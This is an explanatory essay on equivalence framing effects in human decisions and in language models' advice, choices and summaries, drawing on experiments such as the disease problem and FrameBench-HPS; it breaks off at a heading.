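# Equivalence framing effects and whether any presentation can be neutral

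## What equivalence framing is and why every statement uses a frame

Equivalence framing is the choice among descriptions of a fact that are true in exactly the same circumstances, called equivalence frames. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Listeners often respond differently to equivalent descriptions. An equivalence framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice that arises because the speaker used one such description instead of another.

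The surgery figures come from a 1982 experiment on lung cancer, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. One group of respondents read survival figures for two treatments. Out of 100 surgery patients, 90 survived the operation and recovery, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. A second group read the same statistics as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Part of radiation's appeal is that nobody dies during the treatment, and this seems to matter more to people when described as a fall in immediate deaths from 10% to zero than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less affected by the framing than clinic patients.

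A frame-dependent listener would choose differently under two equivalent descriptions, while a consistent chooser would make the same choice under every equivalent description on offer. Nobody in the two groups read both versions, so we can't tell from the percentages who was frame-dependent. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 must be frame-dependent, because the share choosing radiation rose by 26 percentage points.

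### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease likely to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes and could take the scientific estimates as exact. The options and the share choosing each were as follows.

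| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will: 78% |

The two sure programmes are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The two risky programmes are also the same gamble, and every option in the table leaves 200 people alive on average. Standard decision theory allows a person to prefer either certainty or gambling, but not to choose the sure programme in the first row and the gamble in the second.

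The gap between the groups here is 50 points, so at least half of such students must be frame-dependent. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, takes the figures to mean that roughly a quarter of participants showed no effect. A comparison of two separate groups cannot establish that, because some of the 78% who gambled on the second wording might well have gambled on the first too, had they seen it.

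Tversky and Kahneman also showed both versions to the same people and discussed their answers with them. Many still preferred the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about lives lost, even though they wanted their two answers to agree. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the effect is more like a visual illusion than an arithmetic mistake. Hundreds of later experiments have replicated the effect, though its strength varies.

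### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people actually choose between risky options. In the standard model, expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory replaces both ingredients. For an option that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q*, the value is

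π(*p*)·*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)·*v*(*y*).

The function *v* measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, a state the person treats as normal. The function π turns probabilities into decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

The wording of the disease problem changes the reference point. "200 people will be saved" encourages the reader to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "400 people will die" encourages the reader to start from no deaths and count losses. The value curve flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions, so the first hundred lives count for more than the sixth hundred. If, for illustration, value grows with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the sure programme is preferred.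 In the other wording, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble is preferred. The flattening therefore makes people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the claim that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion doesn't change the choice in this example. Doubling the pain of every loss gives −40 for the sure option and about −32.7 for the gamble, so the gamble still has the higher value. The decision weights favor the same choices as the curve, because people underweight both the one-third chance of saving everyone and the two-thirds chance of losing everyone. Tversky and Kahneman note that wording would make no difference if *v* and π were straight lines.

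### Description invariance

The students' answers conflict with description invariance, the principle that a rational choice should not depend on which equivalent description the chooser receives. In their 1986 paper Tversky and Kahneman set it beside three other assumptions behind expected utility theory:

- cancellation: ignore any state of the world in which all the options turn out the same
- transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C
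- dominance: take an option that is better in one state of the world and at least as good in all the others

Many theorists had by then given up cancellation to bring the theory closer to behaviour, and some had given up transitivity. They kept invariance, usually without stating it as an axiom, because a typical model treats an option as a random variable, in effect a list of outcomes with their probabilities. "90 survive" and "10 die" produce the same list, and the model doesn't include which wording the chooser heard.

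A more practical argument for the principle is that people who break it can end up with less money for certain. In one of the 1981 problems, 150 respondents made two choices side by side. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both picks were accepting a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite picks give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose. When another 86 people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better pair.

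In that case, adding up the options shows which answer to drop. Doing so doesn't settle the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range, where the relative height of two peaks can seem to change as the viewer moves. A surveyor can measure the peaks, but nobody has an independent measure of how attractive a programme is. So evidence that wording changed a choice does not by itself show which wording led to the right choice.

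Invariance also assumes that equivalent descriptions give a listener the same information, but descriptions that are true in the same circumstances may not do so. A stricter condition, information equivalence, requires that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's choice of frame. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* gives the example of a course with a 60% success rate and so a 40% failure rate, where the figure a speaker prefers to give might itself tell the listener something relevant.

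### Attribute framing and risky-choice framing

By the late 1990s, studies of positive and negative wording had produced mixed results. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) blamed this partly on researchers using one word for several different manipulations, and proposed a typology that is still in use.

Risky-choice framing means describing a choice between a sure and a risky option in terms of gains or of losses, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing means describing one property of one thing positively or negatively, such as minced beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". A shopper judging the beef faces no gamble, so attitudes to risk cannot explain a difference in the ratings. According to Kühberger, most researchers favour the explanation that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. The typology also includes goal framing,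 which means encouraging an act by describing either the benefits of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it. Its effects appear to be very small, and the two messages need not be strictly equivalent.

*Extending decision making competence to special populations*, a pilot study with autistic participants, measured both main types of equivalence framing. For attribute framing, participants rated things such as ground beef on a six-point scale, with the beef described as "85% lean" in one session and "15% fat" in another. For risky-choice framing, they marked how strongly they preferred the sure or the risky option, once under each wording. Because each person answered both versions, the gap between their answers gives some indication of how framing affects them, though part of it may be ordinary inconsistency.

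Real cases do not always fit one type of framing. "90% survive" is attribute framing on its own, but the lung cancer question had people choose between two treatments. It is not quite the standard risky-choice problem either, because both treatments carried risk.

### What equivalence framing is not

Several other ways of influencing a choice are also called framing or closely resemble it. We can distinguish them from equivalence framing by checking whether one description could be true while the other is false. If so, the descriptions are not equivalence frames, however strongly they affect people.

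A politician may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget. Kühberger takes this example from James Druckman, who distinguished such emphasis framing from equivalence framing. Either description can be true without the other, since humane aid may cost little and expensive aid may help nobody. In one count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, about 60% studied emphasis framing and about 20% studied equivalent wordings.

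Omission fails the test in another way. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) discusses a breast screening page from Britain's National Health Service, where the only figure for the benefit was that screening saves around 1,300 lives a year in the UK. That could be true whether a hundred thousand women attended or several million, and a woman deciding whether to go needs to know which. She can't work out the number screened from that figure, whereas a patient who hears "90% survive" can get the missing 10% by subtraction.

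A preselected default changes what happens when someone does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people whether they would donate their organs. *In the Literature (2005)* reports that 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preset. Someone who ignores the form becomes a donor only under the opt-out version, so the opt-in and opt-out forms differ in fact, even though one click was enough to change the answer. The psychology may still overlap with that of equivalence framing, since a default can set a reference point and suggest a recommendation, as *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* observes.

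Relative risk without the baseline is the easiest of these to mistake for an equivalence frame, because it looks like a change of units. As *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out, a treatment that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% halves it, and so does one that cuts a risk from 2% to 1%. "Halves the risk" is therefore true in many situations where "from 10% to 5%" is false. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how readers understood the two formats in a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When readers of the first version guessed the absolute figures, their median guesses were close, at 17 and 9, but individual guesses were much less accurate,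 with a median error of 11 points on the higher figure and 6 on the lower. The median reader of the second version recalled both numbers exactly.

Once the baseline is given, the relative and absolute versions are equivalent, but they are not equally easy to understand. In an earlier study that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% of patients who had both the baseline and the relative change could identify the absolute benefit.

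### Why a speaker has to select a frame, and what a rule could govern

The frame in "90% survive" can't be removed in the way that some other presentation problems can be fixed. A writer can often repair an omission by adding the missing fact, or a relative risk by adding the baseline, and a form can leave out the preset option. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, treat framing as a built-in feature of communication, because a message must take some particular form and the same event always allows several. A surgeon can mention the survivors, the deaths or both, but mentioning both still means putting one first. Leaving out both would withhold something the patient needs. Even a doctor who doesn't want to steer the patient has to choose from these options. Whether any of them could count as neutral is a separate and harder question.

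Like a surgeon, a language model that answers questions about operations has to choose how to frame the odds. Framing can also influence the model's own answers, as it can a patient's decision. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice (2026)*, seven models changed some of their advice when the same probabilities were presented as losses instead of gains.

The usual rules of honest speech, which prohibit lies and misleading omissions, do not cover this kind of influence. "90% survive" and "10% die" are both true, and neither leaves out information that the other contains, so both are allowed. A rule that did cover it would have to govern either the choice of words or their effect.

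An output-level rule is a rule people can apply by looking only at the text, without predicting how anyone will react. One such rule, the default-frame rule, permits only one frame for a given kind of fact. For example, a food law might require labels to give the percentage of fat and never the percentage of lean. ("Default" here means a standard wording, not a preselected option.) Another, the both-frames rule, requires the complementary descriptions to appear together, as in "of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die".

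An outcome-level rule judges a text by its actual or predicted effect on the listener. A hospital following one might test two true leaflets on patients and withdraw the one that pushed more of them towards surgery than would choose it on reflection. The hospital would need to know how patients respond to each wording and what they would choose on reflection. If a patient's choice depends on the frame, there may be no clear answer about what they would choose on reflection. An output-level rule judges only the text, so an inspector needs only the leaflet. But the inspector will find nothing false in it and nothing missing that a reader could not work out, and some readers will still choose differently because of its wording. It is therefore unclear whether a rule about the text alone can deal with influence that works through true and equivalent wording.

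## How far equivalent wording shifts people's choices and language models' advice

The effect of equivalent wording ranges from nothing detectable to gaps of almost 80 percentage points, depending on the task, the reader and how clear the figures are. Most of the evidence on people comes from hypothetical choices. Research on language models is newer and mostly tests whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. Researchers know much less about how models frame information in their own writing.

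### The lung cancer experiment

The surgery and radiation figures in the previous section come from McNeil and colleagues' *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). The researchers asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose a treatment.

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, overall, 75% chose surgery after reading about survival and 58% after reading about deaths. This 17-point gap is smaller than the 26 points in Tversky and Kahneman's account, which seems to cover only some versions of the questionnaire. In a simplified, second-hand account, the teaching exercise *Puzzle* reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they heard that 90% survive the first month and 50% when they heard that 10% die.

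Surgery is the riskier treatment in the short run, so the positive wording made people more willing to accept a risk, whereas in the disease problem it made them less willing. Knowing that a frame is positive is therefore not enough to predict whether it will make people more or less willing to take a risk.

### What happened when the figures were easier to read

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers of the mortality version had misunderstood it. Each of its figures for surgery (10, 32 and 66 deaths per 100 patients) includes the earlier deaths. But people usually expect each new number in a message to give new information, so they may add the figures up. Surgery then appears to kill 108 patients out of 100, and radiation 101. The correct five-year figures are 66 and 78, so the mistake makes surgery look deadlier than radiation over five years when it is less deadly. Readers of the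 survival version are less likely to make this mistake, because the 34 people alive after five years are obviously among the 68 alive after one.

They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan: 50 in medicine, 50 in statistics and 50 from other departments. The share choosing surgery was 81% with survival figures and 20% with mortality figures, a far larger gap than in 1982. All three groups showed the effect, the statistics students most strongly. Several participants remarked that the numbers didn't add up, and some did the mistaken sum aloud.

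In a second experiment, half of the 180 students read the original cumulative figures and half read a "linear progression", in which the mortality version reported 10 deaths during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years.

| Format | Chose surgery, survival wording | Chose surgery, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Linear progression | 73.3% | 71.1% |

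A third experiment, with 430 people online, used only mortality figures. Among those who read the cumulative format, 17% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% for the linear format and 59% for a third format that gave the deaths in each interval separately. Of the people who saw cumulative figures, 51.8% thought the numbers were wrong, compared with roughly 11% for each of the other formats. Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading cumulative figures, 45% justified the choice by its long-term benefits, although more radiation patients die in the long term.

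These results weaken the most famous medical example of equivalence framing. If many readers of the mortality version wrongly believed that surgery kills more people in the long run, they were responding to a mistake about the facts rather than to a different description of them. A hospital could prevent that mistake by writing more clearly, without having to choose between survival and mortality figures.

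The reanalysis doesn't rule out a remaining framing effect. With 45 people in each of the two linear groups, the 95% confidence interval around the two-point gap runs from roughly −16 to +21 points, which includes the 17 points found in 1982. Earlier studies with separate intervals also conflict. Macchi and Zulato report that Almashat and colleagues found a framing effect in 2008, while Tengs found none in 1987. We also can't assume that the physicians of 1982 made the mistake as often as the students in Milan, who showed a much larger effect. Misplaced addition also can't explain framing effects where there is nothing to add, as with "75% lean" and "25% fat".

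### Where the effect is strong or weak in people

The disease problem has no running totals, and its result has replicated well. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) reproduced the reversal with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect at about half its original size. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of risky-choice framing found a small to moderate average effect across 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants, with large differences between research designs. The 50-point gap of 1981 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of typical gain or loss wording.

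The standard example of attribute framing is a 1988 study by Levin and Gaeth, in which people judged ground beef more favourably when it was labelled 75% lean rather than 25% fat. The difference shrank when they tasted the meat, which gave them some direct evidence beyond the label.

Personal experience may work in a similar way in medicine. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a 2011 study by Woodhead on the choice between surgery and radiation. Positive wording made surgery more popular among people who relied on the scenario's figures rather than on experience. The review also covers an experiment in which negative wording made a more toxic but more effective treatment less attractive.

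Real treatment decisions give the weakest support for a large effect. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied 100 patients who were deciding with their physicians on further therapy for breast cancer. They expected negative framing to push patients towards more aggressive, nonstandard treatment, but found no significant association between the framing and the type of treatment. A sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate effect, and because the study observed real conversations, the wording may have varied with other things the physician did, such as recommending a treatment. Still, a patient making this decision can question a physician and usually has other sources of information, unlike the reader of a two-sentence vignette. The expected direction was also the opposite of what the toxic-treatment experiment found, so even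 specialists have trouble predicting which way a frame will push people.

If other information dilutes the effect, people who read more before choosing should be less sensitive to the frame. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) examined this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, which included a comparison with 198 students. Each student made four choices between a safe and a risky option and could first open up to four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened two or more, there was no clear difference between the two wordings.

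That pattern fits the idea but is weak evidence for it. The students chose how much to read, and the two gain scenarios always came before the two loss scenarios and covered different topics. In an earlier study of the disease problem that Chandramouli and Gernand cite, the frame changed people's choices but not which information they looked up.

### How many people change their choice

All of these percentages compare groups, and the gap between two groups is only a minimum for the share of people whom the wording affects. Suppose a fraction *a* of people would choose surgery under one wording and a fraction *b* under the other. If *c* is the fraction who would choose it both times, the frame-dependent fraction is

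*a* + *b* − 2*c*.

Since *c* can't be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*, the frame-dependent fraction is at least the gap between them. When *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, *c* can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1, so the fraction can be as high as 2 − *a* − *b*.

For the overall lung cancer result of 75% and 58%, between 17% and 67% of people could be frame-dependent. For the linear format, where the effect seemed to vanish, the range is about 2% to 56%. The upper figures are logical limits, not estimates, because they require as many people as possible to switch against the average shift. Even so, a small average effect can't establish that a frame is harmless, since two large groups of listeners might be moving in opposite directions.

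Asking the same people both questions would narrow the range, but people may remember their first answer and try to match it, and some would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same. With a language model, researchers can avoid the first problem by asking each version in a fresh session, and they can measure the second by repeating the identical question.

### Language models as readers: advice

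*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, from October 2026, uses a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS. It contains 240 invented situations in which someone has to decide whether to do something consequential, such as start a treatment, make an investment or pursue a legal claim. There are 60 situations in each of four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. The researchers gave every situation four possible chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), then worded each chance as a gain ("80% chance of success") or a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding").

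They also wrote a third version, which they labelled neutral. It avoided distinctly positive or negative words but still gave the probability of the good outcome, so even a benchmark designed to isolate framing had to present one side in its neutral condition. The researchers recognised this and left the version out of their main comparison.

There were 2,880 prompts across the three wordings. Seven models released between 2024 and 2026 answered each prompt independently with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of the 6,644 complete sets of answers (32.4%). Only 42 sets (0.63%) contained a switch between "yes" and "no".

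All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 sets, the model answered "uncertain" under gain wording and advised against acting under loss wording. In another 681, its answer went from "yes" to "uncertain". These make up 92% of all the changes, so when the advice changed, it was usually more cautious under loss wording. Counting only reversals would miss these changes, even though "no" and "uncertain" are different advice.

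The share of changed recommendations ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near the bottom at 22.8%, and GPT-5 was close to the average at 33.4%. Loss wording raised the average risk rating that each model gave. The rise was greatest when success was unlikely. It was about half a point on the five-point scale for a 20% chance of success and a tenth of a point for an 80% chance.

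Some of this could have been randomness, since a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The researchers therefore took three of the models and 32 situations, rewrote the questions in a conversational style, and ran each question three times. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when the frames were opposite.

That comparison rules out chance variation between runs, but not the possibility that a model reacts to any change of wording, whether or not it turns a gain into a loss. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) retold moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas in different styles, which changed an average of 28.6% of decisions. Retelling a dilemma in terms of particular values changed 36% to 47% of the decisions of three small models, while paraphrasing it without any deliberate framing changed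 18% to 22%. More vivid wording changed about as many decisions as paraphrasing did, or fewer.

Many of their retellings also go beyond equivalence framing. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and either description could be true without the other. The statements in FrameBench-HPS are much closer to equivalent. Random sensitivity to wording is also unlikely to explain its main result. It should produce changes in both directions, but 92% of the changes went from a more favourable answer under gain wording to a less favourable one under loss wording.

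#### Stating both probabilities

The researchers also tried to reduce the effect on the same three models and 32 situations. Rewriting the question to state both probabilities in a common form cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when one wording was simply repeated. The difference in risk ratings also disappeared. Instructing the model to work out the complementary probability and rely on the underlying numbers reduced the share only to 22.8%.

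Part of this success follows from the method, because putting both versions into a common form makes the two prompts more alike, and models tend to give similar answers to similar prompts. Developers of advice systems can still use the method to rewrite a user's question before the model answers it. But the test measured only whether the answers agreed, so a model that gave the same poor advice under both frames would pass.

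### Language models as readers: choices

Other studies have the model choose for itself instead of advising someone. The largest difference appears in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested 82 models from 11 families on a question about a vote by all of humanity. In the first wording, the model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of people did the same. In the second, B voters would die if A won a majority, and everyone would survive if B did. Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second.

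The choices of ten of the eleven model families shifted strongly. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went only from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%.

Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, but this holds only if the reader fills in some gaps. The first wording guarantees that A voters survive. The second doesn't state what happens to them if A wins, or what happens to anyone in an exact tie. Only the second mentions that everyone can survive. By the test in the previous section, these are not strict equivalence frames, because a literal reader could imagine the second being true and the first false. The 64-point difference shows that models respond strongly to which consequences a prompt spells out, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond when two prompts contain the same information.

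Chandramouli and Gernand stayed closer to the disease problem, asking six models to choose between keeping a third of something for certain and gambling on keeping all of it. The choices involved an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each presented in both gain and loss wording. Before answering, a model could open none, two, three or four of the same cards that the students saw. The table gives the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

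| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model showed the pattern people usually show in this task, in most cases more strongly than the students did. Reading more cards was generally associated with a smaller gap, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

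The cards may have reduced the framing effect in the other five for reasons other than simply providing more information. Most of the extra facts counted against the gamble, so they gave a model that was gambling under loss wording new reasons to stop. Some cards also restated the outcomes in the opposite frame. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two, because a model with cards first had to pick which ones to read.

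Much of the remaining trouble came from the outbreak scenario. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, they took the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. When the safe option was "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 took it only 73% of the time and GPT-4o only 66%. This may be because the wording closely resembles the disease problem of 1981, which may have appeared many times in the models' training data, but Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test that explanation. The explicit mention of deaths could also be responsible.

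The gap also depended on exact phrasing. Without cards, it varied between paraphrases of the same scenarios by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 for the least steady. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a model called Muse Glimmer chose between two flights. In the original wording, putting "only" before the cheaper flight's $200 price raised the probability of choosing that flight from 0.44 to 0.53. Across many rewordings of the same question, "only" raised the probability in 347 cases and lowered it in 429. Testing only the original wording would therefore have shown a framing effect in the less common direction. A finding averaged over 240 situations deserves more confidence than one from a single vignette, even if the single result is large.

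#### Does reasoning remove the effect?

There is some evidence that models which reason before answering are less affected by wording. In 2026, Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording, while reasoning models largely were not. The large gaps in Chandramouli and Gernand's own results don't conflict with this, because they tested only models that answered directly and switched off the thinking step in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

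*More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) found a similar effect in arithmetic. Six models were given 300 problems comparing two people's spending, time or activities, and the question sometimes contained the word "more", "less" or "equal". The models' wrong answers tended to match that word. In some conditions, a question containing "equal" led a model to answer "equal" wrongly in up to 94% of the cases where it could make that mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Because each problem has a correct answer, the study can show that the wording made the models less accurate, which a study of preferences can't do.

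The advice results suggest that reasoning helps less when there is no correct answer. In FrameBench-HPS, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning and had the lowest rate of the seven models, but it still changed 21.6% of its recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, changed 32.6%. In a gamble with exact odds, a model can calculate that both wordings describe the same outcomes and apply the same rule to them. Most of the advice situations leave out how much the person values success or fears failure, so a model could work out that the two probabilities are equivalent and still have to make a judgment, which the wording could influence.

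### Language models as writers

A model's own wording also frames information for its readers. Researchers have mostly studied this through summaries, where they can compare the model's text with the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers counted a framing change when the two labels differed.

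For three of the models, between 14.5% and 16% of the review summaries changed label. For the fourth, Phi-3-mini, 34.5% did. The rates for news interviews were between 22% and 26%. Most of the changes were mild. The most common change for reviews was from positive to neutral, and no more than 2.2% of any model's summaries switched between positive and negative.

The final version of this work, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 26.4% across five model families. The newer models were no better than the older ones. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B had rates of about 27% for reviews and 42% to 46% for news.

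These figures are a rough measure of framing at best. One reviewer objected that a single label can't represent the many texts that mix praise and criticism. A label can also change because the summary left something out, which this report defines as omission, not equivalence framing. Any summary, including one written by a person, loses some of the original's tone.

The final study also tested whether the changes affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as customers being 32% more likely to buy.

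Even so, the result is weak evidence about the average summary, because the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are among the rarest. The most common change they found in reviews, from positive to neutral, might well make people less likely to buy.

In a larger, preregistered experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026, *First Impressions*) showed 278 people a product's description, followed by customer reviews and an Amazon-style AI summary in varying order. Participants rated the product after each step. The summaries changed both their attitudes and their stated willingness to buy. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, and summaries had more effect when people read them before the reviews. Participants still rated the reviews as more helpful, which suggests that some underestimated how much the summary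 had affected them.

But the positive and negative summaries contained different facts. For instance, the researchers made a camera summary negative by changing a fast autofocus to a slow one. Readers who liked the camera less after reading that its autofocus was slow were responding sensibly.

Political opinions also shifted slightly in an experiment with accounts of historical events. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that the average opinion was 3.47 after people read Wikipedia's text and 3.57, which is more liberal, after they read a chatbot's default summary. Here too, the two texts could have differed in which facts they included.

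These experiments show that people act on what models write, but none gave people two equivalent sentences written by a model, so they don't isolate the effect of a model's choice of frame. The studies of human framing give no obvious reason why "10% die" should affect a patient less when it comes from a chatbot than from a leaflet.

A small part of *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* comes closest to a direct test. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them or how the question had been worded. On a five-point scale, they judged the answers to loss-worded questions to present more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and to be more directive (3.55 against 3.23). The raters agreed only moderately and weren't making the decisions, but the difference was large enough for them to notice. A user who asks about the chance of failure may get an answer that makes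 the risk sound greater and gives firmer direction than the answer to a user who asks about the chance of success.

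## Whether equivalent descriptions carry the same information

Many researchers regard framing effects as proof that people choose irrationally. The argument has three premises.

1. "90% survive" and "10% die" are equivalent, because each is true exactly when the other is.
2. Equivalent descriptions give a listener the same reasons for and against an operation.
3. Some listeners would accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other.

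These listeners therefore change their choice without any change in their reasons. Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1986 that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. In their view, framing effects are too common to leave out of an accurate description and impossible to justify.

The experiments in the previous section support the claim that some people choose differently, but it is uncertain how many do. Critics have attacked the other two premises, though both look like simple arithmetic. A listener may learn something from which description a speaker chose. A listener may also take the numbers to mean something the researcher didn't intend, in which case the descriptions were not equivalent for that person.

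### What a listener can learn from the speaker's choice of words

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because a listener can learn from the speaker's choice of wording. A patient whose surgeon says "90% survive" knows that the surgeon could have said "10% die" instead. If surgeons tend to use one wording in some situations and the other in different situations, the choice is evidence about the situation. Sher and McKenzie trace the opposite assumption to the fact that anything that follows from one statement also follows from the other. This is correct, but a patient hears the survival rate in a particular wording, and so also learns which wording the surgeon chose.

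McKenzie and Nelson showed in 2003 that people choose words in this way. Speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had been empty. Listeners made the matching inference. Participants read that Mary left her kitchen briefly and came back to find that the contents of her glass had changed. Each participant read one description of the glass's current state and judged whether it had been full or empty before. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, gives the percentages who answered "full".

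| Water in the glass now | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. In the middle row, people given "half full" were evenly divided on whether the glass had been full, while four in five of those given "half empty" thought it had. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, explain that people usually describe containers by how full they are, so a listener learns more when a speaker says how empty one is. McKenzie and Nelson found a similar inference in medicine. Participants were more likely to think an old treatment had been worse if they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than if they read that it had a 50% mortality rate.

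Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, disguised their test as a small chore because people filling in a questionnaire might guess what the researcher is after. Each participant sat in front of two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. The researchers asked some participants to pour water from one to the other and put "a half-full cup" in a marked place, and asked others for "a half-empty cup". Both cups held the same amount after the pouring, so either cup met the request. Participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. The pattern also held for quarters, and follow-up questions showed that participants hadn't worked out the purpose of the test.

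The choice between logically equivalent frames can convey information, which researchers call information leakage. Sher and McKenzie therefore replaced logical equivalence with information equivalence, which requires the choice of frame to be uninformative. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but they are not information equivalent for anyone who cares what was in the glass earlier. The claim that equivalent descriptions give the same reasons is safe only if "equivalent" means information equivalent.

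### A worked example

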